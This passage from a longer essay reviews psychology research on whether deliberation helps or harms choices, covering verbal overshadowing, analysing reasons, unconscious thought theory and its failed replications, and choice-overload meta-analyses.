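Schooler had already found, in a 1990 paper with Engstler-Schooler, that putting things into words can harm memory. People watched a film of a bank robbery, then either wrote a description of the robber or listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up. This effect, called verbal overshadowing, matters here because an identification is either right or wrong, unlike a liking for jam.

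Later experiments tended to find smaller effects, and many were too small to be reliable. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and dozens of co-authors (2014) therefore ran preregistered replications in many laboratories, using materials that Schooler supplied, and published the results in *Registered replication report*. Participants watched a 44-second film, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and then looked at eight faces. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword, which the original plan mistakenly put after the description instead of before it. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 of the 31 laboratories then also ran the experiment in the intended order.

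| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Effect of describing the robber on correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4 points | −7 to −1 |
| Film, crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16 points | −20 to −12 |

The second effect is large, and all 22 laboratories found it in the same direction. The first is so small that no single laboratory could distinguish it from zero, although each aimed for at least 50 people per group. One possible reason for the difference is that the harm wears off within 20 minutes of writing the description. But changing the order also changed how long people waited between seeing the robber and describing him, so the two experiments don't show whether this is the reason.

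Some of the effect may come from caution. *When words hurt* distinguishes three explanations of verbal overshadowing. The words may interfere with the memory, describing a face may shift people to a less suitable way of processing it, or describing it may make them more reluctant to choose anyone. The replications give some support to the third explanation. When people who had described the robber made a mistake, they were more likely than the control group to say he was not in the line-up, and less likely to pick an innocent person. The robber was always in the line-up, so saying he was absent always counted as an error. In a real line-up without the culprit, the same caution would protect innocent people.

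Verbal overshadowing is the best-replicated finding in this part of the field, but it concerns memory for things no longer in view. Someone listing a poster's merits while looking at it can check the words against the picture, so verbal overshadowing is only indirect evidence about preferences.

### Preferences that change within the hour

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, judged the quality of ratings by their consistency. Dijksterhuis is the main proponent of the claim that people choose better after distraction than after deliberation. Students rated the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, on a scale with a range of 50 points. The researchers told some students to think hard and generate clear reasons before each rating, and others to go by their first impression. The table shows how far the average rating moved between the two sessions.

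| What people rated | Participants | Change after deliberating | Change after a first impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

In the jelly bean experiment, a third group received no advice on how to decide. Their ratings moved by 3.4 points, about as little as those of the first-impression group, so the difference seems to come from deliberation making people less consistent. Half of the paintings came from New York's Museum of Modern Art and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. People who deliberated were less consistent in their judgments and no better at telling which paintings came from which museum.

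Nordgren and Dijksterhuis think that people who deliberate weigh the same features differently each time. They cite an experiment by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) in which people who thought about their reasons were less consistent in how they weighted the features of faces. Such a person might find a hooked nose attractive at one time and unattractive at another. This would also explain why deliberation made no clear difference for apartments with only three features, where there is less to weigh.

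*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products. The more people relied on their emotional reactions, the more consistent their preferences were.

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's results warrant caution. The students who "deliberated" about the Chinese characters spent 4.6 seconds on each in the first session, against 2.4 seconds for the others. Yet in a 2010 Kellogg Insight magazine article about the research, Nordgren advises house-hunters to narrow the choice by rules such as location and price, and then trust their first impressions.

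The statistics are also a little suspicious. The five experiments' main results all had p-values (the chance of a difference at least that large if deliberation had no effect) between about 0.03 and 0.06. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. If the effect were real and the experiments large enough to detect it, some of the values would probably be much smaller. Some less favourable analyses or experiments may therefore have gone unreported.

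Even if the finding is real, more consistent judgments are not necessarily better. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis point out that a person who judges apartments only by counting the electrical sockets in the kitchen will reach the same verdict every time. A person may also change a rating because they noticed something new, but in these experiments that change counts as a fault.

### Did the time do the harm, or the task?

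The jam and poster experiments varied the method and not the time, since both groups spent some time writing. Their findings are weaker evidence of negative returns than they seem, because they don't show how people would have done if they had spent the same minutes tasting the jams again or looking quietly at the posters.

Other findings also suggest that the task of analysing reasons, rather than the time spent thinking, disrupts attitudes. Wilson and colleagues cite two papers from 1986 which found that focusing on feelings without trying to explain them does not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way. In another study, Wilson and Kraft found that people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. If thinking time itself did the damage, four rounds should have changed attitudes more. The three extra rounds did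 not undo the change either, so more of the same thinking is not a cure.

In the last experiment by Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, all 93 participants deliberated. Some considered only how symmetrical a Chinese character was, and their ratings changed by 5.6 points between sessions. Others considered five features, and their ratings changed by 7.3 points. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

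Wilson and colleagues concede that experts are a doubtful standard for the taste of jam, and they ran the poster experiment partly for that reason. The objection is weaker for the course experiment, because fellow students' evaluations predict fairly well whether a student will like a course, and probably better than a professional taster's opinion predicts whether a student will like a jam.

In the extract in The MIT Press Reader, Newell and Shanks make two further objections to the jam experiment. One is that students who had just written that they loved a jam's fruitiness may have felt obliged to rate it highly, in case someone checked whether their answers matched. That could explain why reasons and ratings agreed so closely. In the poster experiment, Wilson and colleagues reduced this pressure by telling the women that nobody would collect their reasons, and the experimenter put the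 sheets in a bin in front of them. The objection is weaker there, though the women may still have wanted to be consistent for their own sake.

Their other objection concerns memory. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes and relied on whatever was easy to remember. In an early version of the experiment, some students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Only five students did this, so the evidence is weak. If memory is the problem, the remedy is to taste the jam again while thinking about it.

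The poster experiment avoids the memory problem because the posters stayed in view. But women who listed reasons and still chose an art poster had an average satisfaction of −0.10, against +0.23 for women in the control group who chose art. If listing reasons did harm only by making people choose the wrong poster, the two groups should have been equally satisfied. The difference could be chance, and women who chose art despite their reasons may differ from the rest. It could also mean that looking for faults in a picture makes it less enjoyable afterwards, whichever picture one takes home.

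The samples are also small. The shift towards humorous posters amounts to about seven women. With 20 women in each group interviewed by phone, the d of about 0.7 for later satisfaction has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.4, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Newell and Shanks do not mention any repetition of the jam experiment, and nobody appears to have published a large preregistered replication of the jam, course or poster experiments. Some related support comes from Halberstadt and Levine (1999), a study of predicting basketball games that Nordgren and Dijksterhuis cite as another case in which analysing reasons reduced agreement with experts. Still, it is hard to be confident in these results from the early 1990s without large replications, especially since the first estimates of verbal overshadowing were larger than the later ones.

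### Who is affected, and by which choices

Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Others have drawn much stronger lessons. In a teaching video based on the jam experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel tell students that in most cases people have no idea why they feel the way they do. Wilson and colleagues insist they are not attacking introspection in general, and they expect harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with a person's first reaction.

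Such a conflict should be more common among people who know little about a subject, because their beliefs about it are less likely to point in the same direction. In an experiment on political attitudes, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that people with little knowledge of politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The poster experiment gave similar results when Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken:

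| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Later satisfaction, fewer art courses | +0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more art courses | +0.14 | −0.02 |

Among women who had taken more courses, listing reasons made little difference to satisfaction. But this comparison used even smaller groups, because the experimenters had not asked the first eight women about their courses, and the direct test of whether knowledge changed the effect was not significant. The pattern is plausible but needs a larger experiment. If it holds, explaining preferences is less likely to worsen a wine expert's judgment than a beginner's, partly because the expert has words for more of what she tastes.

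The type of choice should matter too. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people have few plausible reasons for liking. Those reasons are probably the real ones, so a buyer can safely list them. A painting, however, has many features that are easy to name but matter little. Even with a painting, wrong reasons do no harm if they happen to support the right choice. Someone who loves a picture for its mood, but explains this by praising its colours, will still choose it.

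The usual advice to list pros and cons may also be safer than the course experiment suggests. In a 1772 letter quoted by Newell and Shanks, Benjamin Franklin told Joseph Priestley to list the reasons for and against a decision in two columns over three or four days. Franklin then judged how much each reason weighed against the others. A student who only rates every feature of every course skips that weighing, and flattening does the most harm when minor features end up counting as much as important ones. The extra days also give people time to think of reasons that did not come to mind at first. Participants in the jam and poster experiments did nothing like this, so those experiments offer little evidence against it.

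Thinking about oneself can also help. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people who had a chance to reflect on themselves gave self-ratings that were closer to their friends' opinions of them. Friends are a better standard for judging self-ratings than experts are for judging jam ratings, because friends have seen how the person behaves, though they can share the person's illusions.

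In other cases the first reaction is the problem. Wilson and colleagues mention fear of public speaking and racial prejudice as feelings that people might do well to change by examining the reasons behind them. Listing reasons could shift those feelings as it shifted the students' liking for Monet, but here the change would be an improvement. The improvement might not last, though, since the women in the poster experiment seem to have gone back to their old tastes within weeks.

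## The case for unconscious thought and its failed replications

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, then at the University of Amsterdam, drew a lesson from the jam and course experiments: if analysing reasons can spoil a choice, people might choose better by keeping their attention off the question. He proposed that people continue to weigh a decision while they are busy with something else, and that for complicated choices this works better than deliberation.

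### Two modes of thought

Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, define conscious thought as thinking about a task while attending to it, and unconscious thought as thinking about it while attending to something else. For example, someone who can't decide between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday sets the question aside, and a day later it suddenly occurs to them that they want to go to Tuscany. That thought is conscious, but the preference formed without attention.

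The two main principles of the theory concern capacity and weighting. Consciousness can hold only about seven items at once and process 10 to 60 bits per second. A reader takes in about 45, roughly a short sentence. The whole human system, including the senses, processes about 11.2 million. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren conclude that a person who deliberates about several houses with a dozen features each must leave out many of the features. They also think that unconscious thought naturally weights each feature about right, while conscious thought gives too much weight to features that are easy to put into words. Wilson and colleagues had used the same idea to explain the poster experiment, but they applied it to people who list their reasons, whereas Dijksterhuis and Nordgren apply it to ordinary deliberation.

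Unlike unconscious thought, conscious thought can follow rules, such as those needed to work out 13 × 14. A person with a strict limit of €600 will reject an apartment at €605 and consider one at €595, but unconscious thought treats the two rents as practically the same. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren therefore recommend conscious thought for simple choices and unconscious thought for complicated ones, which is the reverse of the usual advice.

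The argument from capacity is weaker than it first appears. About 10 million of the 11.2 million bits belong to vision, and processing a street scene quickly may not help with comparing apartments. Dijksterhuis (2004) similarly concedes in *Think Different* that some very powerful computers only sort mail by zip code. The case for the theory therefore depends on experiments.

### Apartments, cars and furniture

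In his first experiment, Dijksterhuis asked 63 students to rate four imaginary apartments in Amsterdam. They saw 48 statements, 12 about each apartment, in random order and for four seconds each. One apartment had eight good features and four bad ones, another had four good and eight bad, and the other two had six of each. Some students rated the apartments immediately. Others thought about them for three minutes first, and a third group spent three minutes on a demanding memory task before rating them.

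Only the distracted students gave the best apartment a higher average rating than the worst. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren write that these students did significantly better than both other groups. But Acker points out that the difference between them and the students who deliberated was not significant at the usual threshold, with a p-value just below 0.08.

In the second experiment, students chose one of four apartments. Of the distracted students, 59% chose the best one, compared with 47% of those who deliberated and 36% of those who chose immediately. Each group had about 30 students, so the gap between distraction and deliberation is three or four people, which could easily be due to chance.

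The students who deliberated did better than those who chose immediately, so even at face value these figures do not show that deliberation does harm. The theory does not predict harm either. Dijksterhuis reasoned that people who deliberate think unconsciously at the same time, so they need not do worse than people who don't think at all.

He also asked the students how they had decided. Among those who had deliberated, 27% said they had made an overall judgment rather than relying on one or two features, compared with 56% of the distracted students. This fits the idea that conscious thought leaves features out. However, people's reports of how they chose are weak evidence, since the shoppers in the jam study explained their preference for a jam they had not chosen.

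*On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006, *Science*) extended the idea to cars. Students read about four cars, with either four or 12 features each, and then spent four minutes deliberating or solving anagrams. Those who deliberated usually picked the best car when there were four features, but with 12 they did no better than guessing. Those who solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, in which students rated the cars. Each group in these experiments had 12 to 22 people.

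Two further studies concerned real purchases. In one, the researchers asked shoppers leaving IKEA and the Bijenkorf, a Dutch department store, how much they had thought about what they bought, then phoned a few weeks later to ask how satisfied they were. People who had thought a lot were less satisfied with their IKEA purchases than people who had thought little, but more satisfied with their Bijenkorf purchases. Dijksterhuis and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the products, since IKEA mainly sells furniture and the Bijenkorf sells simpler things such as clothes and kitchen accessories.

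But nobody distracted these shoppers, and the "unconscious thinkers" were just people who said they had thought little. Someone who loves a sofa at first sight has little to think about and will probably stay happy with it, while someone who finds no sofa they really like may think for weeks and then buy a compromise. Long thought would then correlate with low satisfaction without causing it, just as grandmasters' long thinks correlate with worse moves. The study also had only 27 shoppers from each store. Across all four studies, the main results had p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, a suspiciously narrow range just below the usual threshold.

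Dijksterhuis and van Olden (2006) added a distraction condition to the poster experiment. People chose a poster after a brief look, after nine minutes of thought, or after nine minutes of a distracting task. Some weeks later, the distracted group was the happiest with its posters and wanted about twice as much money to sell them as the group that had deliberated. This experiment tests deliberation better than the original, in which people had to write down their reasons.

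If unconscious thought is a real process, its results should also improve with time. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren report an experiment in which people chose better between possible roommates after seven minutes of distraction than after two. This would be important evidence, but the experiment's data set was one of two that Acker could not obtain for his meta-analysis.

### Had people already decided?

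When Acker repeated the car experiment with Australian students, the results came out in the opposite order. He measured how much higher students rated the best car than the worst on a ten-point scale. The gap was 2.6 points for those who deliberated, 2.0 for those who rated the cars immediately and 1.2 for those who were distracted by a word search. The distracted students rated the second-best car slightly higher, on average, than the best.

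He then pooled this result with those of 16 other experiments:

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction over deliberation | 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.52 |
| Distraction over choosing immediately | 0.19 | −0.05 to 0.43 |
| Deliberation over choosing immediately | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.24 |

Only five of the 17 experiments found a significant difference between distraction and deliberation. All five favoured distraction, and they had the largest effects but the smallest samples.

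One explanation for such small differences is that most participants have already decided before the deliberation or distraction starts. The experimenters ask participants to form an impression of each car, which they can update with every statement they read. Someone who then does a word search only has to remember which car they liked. Lassiter and colleagues (2009) and Waroquier and colleagues (2010) proposed explanations of this kind. If they are right, distraction does not improve the choice, and a distracted group can do better than a deliberating one only if deliberation spoils a good first impression.

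Dijksterhuis and Nordgren have some evidence that distraction does more than this. In one experiment, students read 18 descriptions of a man's behaviour, which showed him to be intelligent, idealistic or extraverted. After a period of distraction, they tended to recall the descriptions grouped by trait, but students who deliberated or recalled them immediately did not. The grouping disappeared if the experimenters told people before the distraction that there would be no more questions about the man. This is hard to explain if people do all the relevant thinking while they read, because everyone had read the same descriptions before the instructions differed. But these experiments measured memory, and better organised memories do not always lead to better choices.

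The theory's defenders replied to the failed replications with a larger meta-analysis. Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2011) pooled published and unpublished experiments and found an average advantage for distraction of 0.218, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.31. They argued that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed replications had not met. It was larger for complicated choices, and when people:

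- tried to form an overall impression of each option
- saw pictures as well as text
- read about one option at a time, with each feature on screen only briefly
- did word-search puzzles during the distraction, and not anagrams
- had only a few minutes between reading and choosing

The role of complexity follows from the theory, but some of the other conditions look arbitrary. Acker had suggested that word searches might weaken the advantage, because searching systematically through letters resembles conscious thought, and that anagrams might strengthen it. Strick and colleagues found the opposite. In a meta-analysis that examines so many details, a few are also likely to appear to matter by chance. The best way to check is to run new experiments that meet all the conditions.

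### A test on the defenders' terms

In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) tried to find the effect by following the recommendations of Strick and colleagues. Of the 55 experiments published by then, 25 had found an advantage for distraction, 26 no significant difference and four an advantage for deliberation. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had every student choose once after deliberating and once after doing word puzzles, so that differences between people could not distort the comparison. When their first experiment found no significant advantage, they tried other conditions that might produce one.

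| Experiment | Students | Chose the best option after deliberating | Chose the best option after word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options with 12 features each | 48 | 52% | 63% |
| The same, after 45 minutes of tiring tasks | 24 | 42% | 42% |
| Eight choices in a row | 32 | 79% | 74% |
| Five options with 15 features each | 24 | 46% | 21% |

None of the experiments showed a significant advantage for distraction. In the first, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn also scored the choices by how important each student considered each feature, and the difference was still not significant. This partly answers the objection that counting good features ignores people's tastes. That objection matters because unconscious thought is supposed to be better at weighting features.

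The last experiment fits the theory least well. According to the theory, more options and features should have made distraction more useful, but the students did better than guessing only after deliberating, not after the word puzzles. The difference between the two conditions was not quite significant in such a small group.

Nieuwenstein and van Rijn also compared 26 earlier experiments with four options and 12 features. In six of the seven that found an advantage for distraction, the people who deliberated had done no better than guessing. This was true of only one of the 19 that found no advantage. Deliberation may have failed in those six experiments for some unknown reason, but chance could also produce this pattern. If 55% of people can find the best car by deliberating, then in about one in eight groups of 20, only eight or fewer will find it. Distraction can then appear to help even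 if the distracted group performs no better than usual.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues sought a more reliable answer in *On making the right choice* (2015) by repeating the first of these experiments with 399 students. They tested the students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had run the original experiments, and again met the conditions that Strick and colleagues preferred. Each student read about four cars and four apartments on separate occasions. The best option in each set had nine good features out of 12, the worst had three and the others had six. The students chose once after deliberating and once after three minutes of word puzzles, in random order.

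Students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.30). For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

A non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first hypothesis was that distraction makes no difference, and the second was that it helps about as much as it had in six experiments by the theory's supporters, in which 62% of distracted people and 31% of deliberating people chose the best option. The students' first choices were 7.83 times more likely under the first hypothesis. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident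 that distraction makes no difference.

The Bayes factor would be lower if the alternative were a smaller effect. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that they had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.218, the average that Strick and colleagues had found. This looks optimistic, because an effect of that size would be a difference of only about eight or nine percentage points in this task. A rough calculation from the students' two choices puts the true difference between 3 points in favour of deliberation and 10 or 11 in favour of distraction. The experiment therefore rules out the large advantage for distraction found in the early studies, but not quite a small one.

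The study by Nieuwenstein and colleagues also removed sex differences as a possible explanation for the conflicting results. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had found that men chose better after deliberating, while women did slightly better after distraction. Dijksterhuis had reported nearly the reverse in 2004, with distraction helping men but not women. Among the 130 men and 269 women in the later study, distraction had about the same effect on both sexes.

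### The experiments that may be missing

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 effect sizes from published experiments on complicated choices, including their own. Of these, 45 were not significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and four significantly favoured deliberation. The average effect favoured distraction, with a g of 0.15 and a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.26. If this estimate is right, about six more people in a hundred would choose the best car after a word puzzle than after deliberating.

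But the larger experiments found either no significant difference or an advantage for deliberation. An experiment with 20 people in each group needs an effect size (g) of about 0.6 to reach significance, while one with 200 in each group needs only about 0.2. So if there is no true effect, publication bias will select small experiments with large effects in the direction the field favours, and those with equally large effects in the other direction will be missing from the literature.

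To correct for this, Nieuwenstein and colleagues used a method called trim and fill. It assumes that the results of small experiments should be spread evenly around the true average, and adds imaginary experiments where real ones seem to be missing. Adding ten reduced the average effect to 0.018, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

The corrected figure is only an estimate, because nobody knows which experiments stayed unpublished, and the test for a lopsided spread was only just significant (p = 0.04). Still, there are good reasons to expect missing results. Nieuwenstein and colleagues point out that it is newsworthy if people choose better after a crossword than after careful thought, but not if they choose worse. They add that when researchers copy the small samples of the original experiments and find the opposite result, journals can reject it because the sample is too small.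 The true average effect is probably between zero and 0.15, which is too small to matter to anyone facing a big decision.

Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* reaches a similar verdict by analyzing 534 statistical results from 44 articles on unconscious thought. It estimates that the tests had, on average, only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result, but 64% of the published results were significant. The gap is a sign of selective reporting, although the program that collected the results did not separate tests of the theory from incidental ones. The number of new articles on the theory has slowly fallen since 2011, while citations have continued to rise.

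Dijksterhuis and Strick defended the general idea again in *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness* (2016). They argued that people can work on an important decision or a scientific problem for months or years, alternating between conscious and unconscious thought. This is plausible, and experiments that use three minutes of word puzzles can't refute it. But those experiments were also the main evidence for the theory, and without them there is little reason to think that the unconscious thought improves the decision.

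### Doctors' diagnoses

Medical cases are a better test than invented cars because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. De Vries and colleagues (2010), a team that included Dijksterhuis, asked clinical psychology students to diagnose two patients from written case descriptions. The students were more accurate after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of thought.

Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled this experiment with the three later studies they could find. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.14, but with so few studies the confidence interval ran from −0.16 to 0.43, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Distraction appeared to help students a little and to make experienced doctors slightly worse, although Dijksterhuis had suggested that experts would benefit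 most.

In one of the later studies, by Mamede and colleagues (2010), doctors diagnosed complicated cases more accurately after deliberating than after doing another task. They deliberated by following a set procedure for each case, so their success may have come from the method rather than the time. But Vadillo and colleagues note that across the four studies, deliberation did not consistently improve decisions either.

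Woolley and colleagues (2015) let one group of family doctors deliberate for as long as they wanted about three difficult cases, and the typical doctor took only seven seconds. The answers weren't obvious, since doctors in the study diagnosed two of the cases correctly only about one time in five, and the third about two times in five. Woolley and colleagues suggest that doctors mostly reach their diagnosis while they read. If so, giving them more time afterwards will do little good unless something prompts them to reconsider.

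### What the extra minutes added

In a 2011 reply to the theory's critics, the psychologist John Bargh raised the point that if people choose equally well after deliberation and distraction, they may lose nothing by not deliberating. Most of these experiments compared conscious thought only with unconscious thought, so the failure of unconscious thought doesn't show that conscious thought helps, though it is often treated that way. When Acker compared deliberation with choosing immediately, he found that deliberation had an average benefit of just 0.08, and the true benefit could well be zero.

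Nieuwenstein and colleagues more directly tested the effect of the time allowed for deliberation. Half of the students who deliberated had to wait three minutes before choosing, while the other half could choose as soon as they were ready.

| | Could choose when ready | Had to wait three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 197 | 202 |
| Average time needed to decide | 23 seconds (measured) | 37 seconds (students' own estimate) |
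| Chose the best option | 56.9% | 59.4% |

Chance alone could easily produce a difference in accuracy this large (p = 0.61). A rough confidence interval runs from a 7-point advantage for choosing when ready to a 12-point advantage for waiting. The extra time is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy by much, but it could still help or hurt modestly.

This result also weakens earlier evidence that too much time does harm. Payne and colleagues had found that people did better when they could set their own pace, taking only 33 to 49 seconds. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn found something similar when they compared two of their experiments. Only 54% of students who had to wait three minutes chose the best option, against 84% of those who could choose when ready. They suggested that a long wait might lead people to doubt a good first choice. But the comparison was between 24 students in one experiment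 and 32 in another, and the later experiment, which assigned 399 students at random, did not reproduce the gap. Payne and colleagues used lotteries with numerical values instead of cars, so a long wait might still do harm in tasks like theirs.

However, the students who waited three minutes estimated that they needed only 37 seconds of that time to think about the choice. In the first experiment by Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 32 of the 48 students said they had spent the rest of the interval thinking about other things. By the theory's definition, their minds were then free for unconscious thought. So the "conscious thought" groups in this field probably spent much of their time not thinking consciously about the choice, which makes the experiments a poor test of both the theory and deliberation.

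The task also gives people little chance to benefit from deliberation. In the 399-student experiment, students saw 48 features for 2.5 seconds each, so they had two minutes to form an opinion before deliberating. While deliberating, they could see only the names and pictures of the options. In the model of Ana's two jobs, each further impression brings new evidence, but these students could only go back over what they remembered. A student who had forgotten which car had good mileage could not look it up. This may be why about 40% of them still missed the best option after three minutes.

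A person buying a real car or apartment can look at the details again and write them down. An experiment by Newell and colleagues (2009) came a little closer to this by showing people all the features of the apartments together for three minutes. People who then deliberated for eight minutes were better at telling the good apartments from the bad ones than those who solved anagrams for the same time. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 23 people, but it suggests that deliberation is more useful when people have had a proper look at the facts.

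## Whether more options make for worse choices

Someone who spends a week choosing a car will probably look at more cars, and consider more of their features, than someone who spends an hour. If long lists of options make people choose badly, longer deliberation could do harm by adding options. Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the claim that more options reduce people's desire to choose or their satisfaction with what they chose. Their experiments vary the number of options, not the time spent choosing, so they are evidence about deliberation only to the extent that people who deliberate longer consider more options.

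The claim that more options make for worse choices is surprising because people can ignore any option they don't want. As in Good's theorem, the best of 24 jams is at least as good as the best of any six of them. Most economic models therefore assume that extra options can't make anyone worse off.

### The jam stall

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence for choice overload in 2000. In a jam experiment separate from Wilson and Schooler's, they set up a tasting table of either six or 24 exotic jams near the entrance of an upscale grocery store. Everyone who stopped at the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Of those who stopped, 30% bought a jam when the table had six, but only 3% did when it had 24.

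About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. Some of the extra visitors may only have been curious, but this explains little of the gap. Out of every 100 shoppers who walked past, about 12 bought a jam when there were six, and about two when there were 24.

In a second experiment, 67 people chose from six or 30 exotic chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They were less satisfied with the chocolates they picked (5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3). When Iyengar and Lepper offered to pay participants in chocolates or money, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six. In a third study, students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

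These effects are large, with a d of about 0.8 for the jams and 0.9 for the chocolates, but they are effects on different outcomes. A shopper who leaves without jam has not necessarily made a bad choice, since she may not need any. The essays come closer to measuring quality, but a student may write a worse essay because she chose a worse topic, had less time left for writing, or kept thinking about the topics she had rejected.

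### An average near zero

Later attempts to reproduce these results failed. Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people and found almost no difference (a d of 0.02). Greifeneder found no overload among 80 people who chose from six or 30 chocolates.

In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled all the experiments they could find, which gave them 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets typically had about six options and the larger ones about 30. The average effect size (d) was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Positive values mean overload, and negative values mean that people did better with more options.

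The results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 30% of such experiments have a true overload effect of at least d = 0.2, and more options help by at least that much in about 26%. But a few extreme experiments may account for most of this variation. When they removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and little unexplained variation remained.

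The number of options in the larger set had no clear effect. This is a problem for a theory about having too many options, although most of the larger sets were similar in size. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited more from a large set than other people did.

### Four conditions for overload

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, tried to find out when overload occurs. From 99 results with 7,202 participants, they identified four conditions that make it more likely:

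- **Choice set complexity**, or how hard the options are to rank. Marta can easily choose from 24 coats if one is both the warmest and the cheapest, but not if each coat is better than the others in some way.
- **Decision task difficulty**, or how hard the circumstances make the choice. The same 24 coats are a bigger problem if the shop closes in five minutes.
- **Preference uncertainty**, or how unsure people are about what they want. Someone who knows she likes dark chocolate with nuts can go straight to it in a box of 30.
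- **Decision goal**, or what people are trying to achieve. Someone who leafs through a wallpaper catalogue for fun may enjoy 300 patterns, while someone who has to order one tonight wants to finish with little effort.

Several experiments created one of these conditions for some people but not others. The table gives the effect sizes for three of these experiments, from the data Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled.

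| What people chose | Effect size (d) with the condition | Effect size (d) without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | 0.72 (no ideal chocolate in mind) | −0.36 (ideal chocolate in mind) |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | 0.81 (six features described) | −0.12 (one feature described) |
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | 1.21 (under time pressure) | 0.08 (no time pressure) |

The differences are large, but the groups were small. Only 21 people chose chocolates under time pressure.

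The evidence for the fourth condition differs in that it mostly shows which selection people would rather choose from. In *Decision Focus and Consumer Choice among Assortments*, Chernev (2006) argued from four experiments that people find large selections less attractive when they keep in mind that they will have to pick something from them. Zhang and Xu (2021) point out in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that in nearly all experiments on decision goals, people chose between a small and a large selection. Such experiments don't show whether people choose worse or feel less satisfied if they get the larger one.

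Once Chernev and colleagues took the conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect of having more options. This seems to contradict the average effect of 0.02 that Scheibehenne and colleagues had found.

### How both meta-analyses can be right

Suppose that more options harm people who don't know what they want, with a d of 0.4, and help people who know what they want by the same amount. If half the experiments test each group, the average effect is zero. It would be correct to report both that average and a reliable overload effect among people with unclear preferences. The average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run, so it doesn't show how more options will affect a particular shopper.

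Chernev and colleagues had already made a similar objection in 2010, arguing that an overall average is uninformative if the effect depends on conditions. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd responded in their 2011 *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* that familiarity could not explain their result, because people had no strong prior preferences or expertise in 58 of their 63 conditions. When they dropped the other conditions, along with those that involved time pressure, the average effect was still only 0.04. Leaving out their own experiments as well raised it to 0.14, which was not significantly different from zero.

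In that reply, they also warned that if researchers add another condition whenever overload fails to appear, nobody will be able to refute the theory. Conditions are useful only if researchers can specify them in advance and then find overload where they expect it. In the 2010 meta-analysis, a large selection was reliably more helpful when people knew what they wanted, but not knowing did not reliably lead to overload.

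A model that includes the conditions can still produce a significant overall effect, because its estimate need not reflect the mix of conditions in past experiments. It could, for example, give equal weight to people with clear and unclear preferences even if most experiments tested only one kind. That is a reasonable way to summarise the data, but the overall effect is then not an estimate of what happens in most shops.

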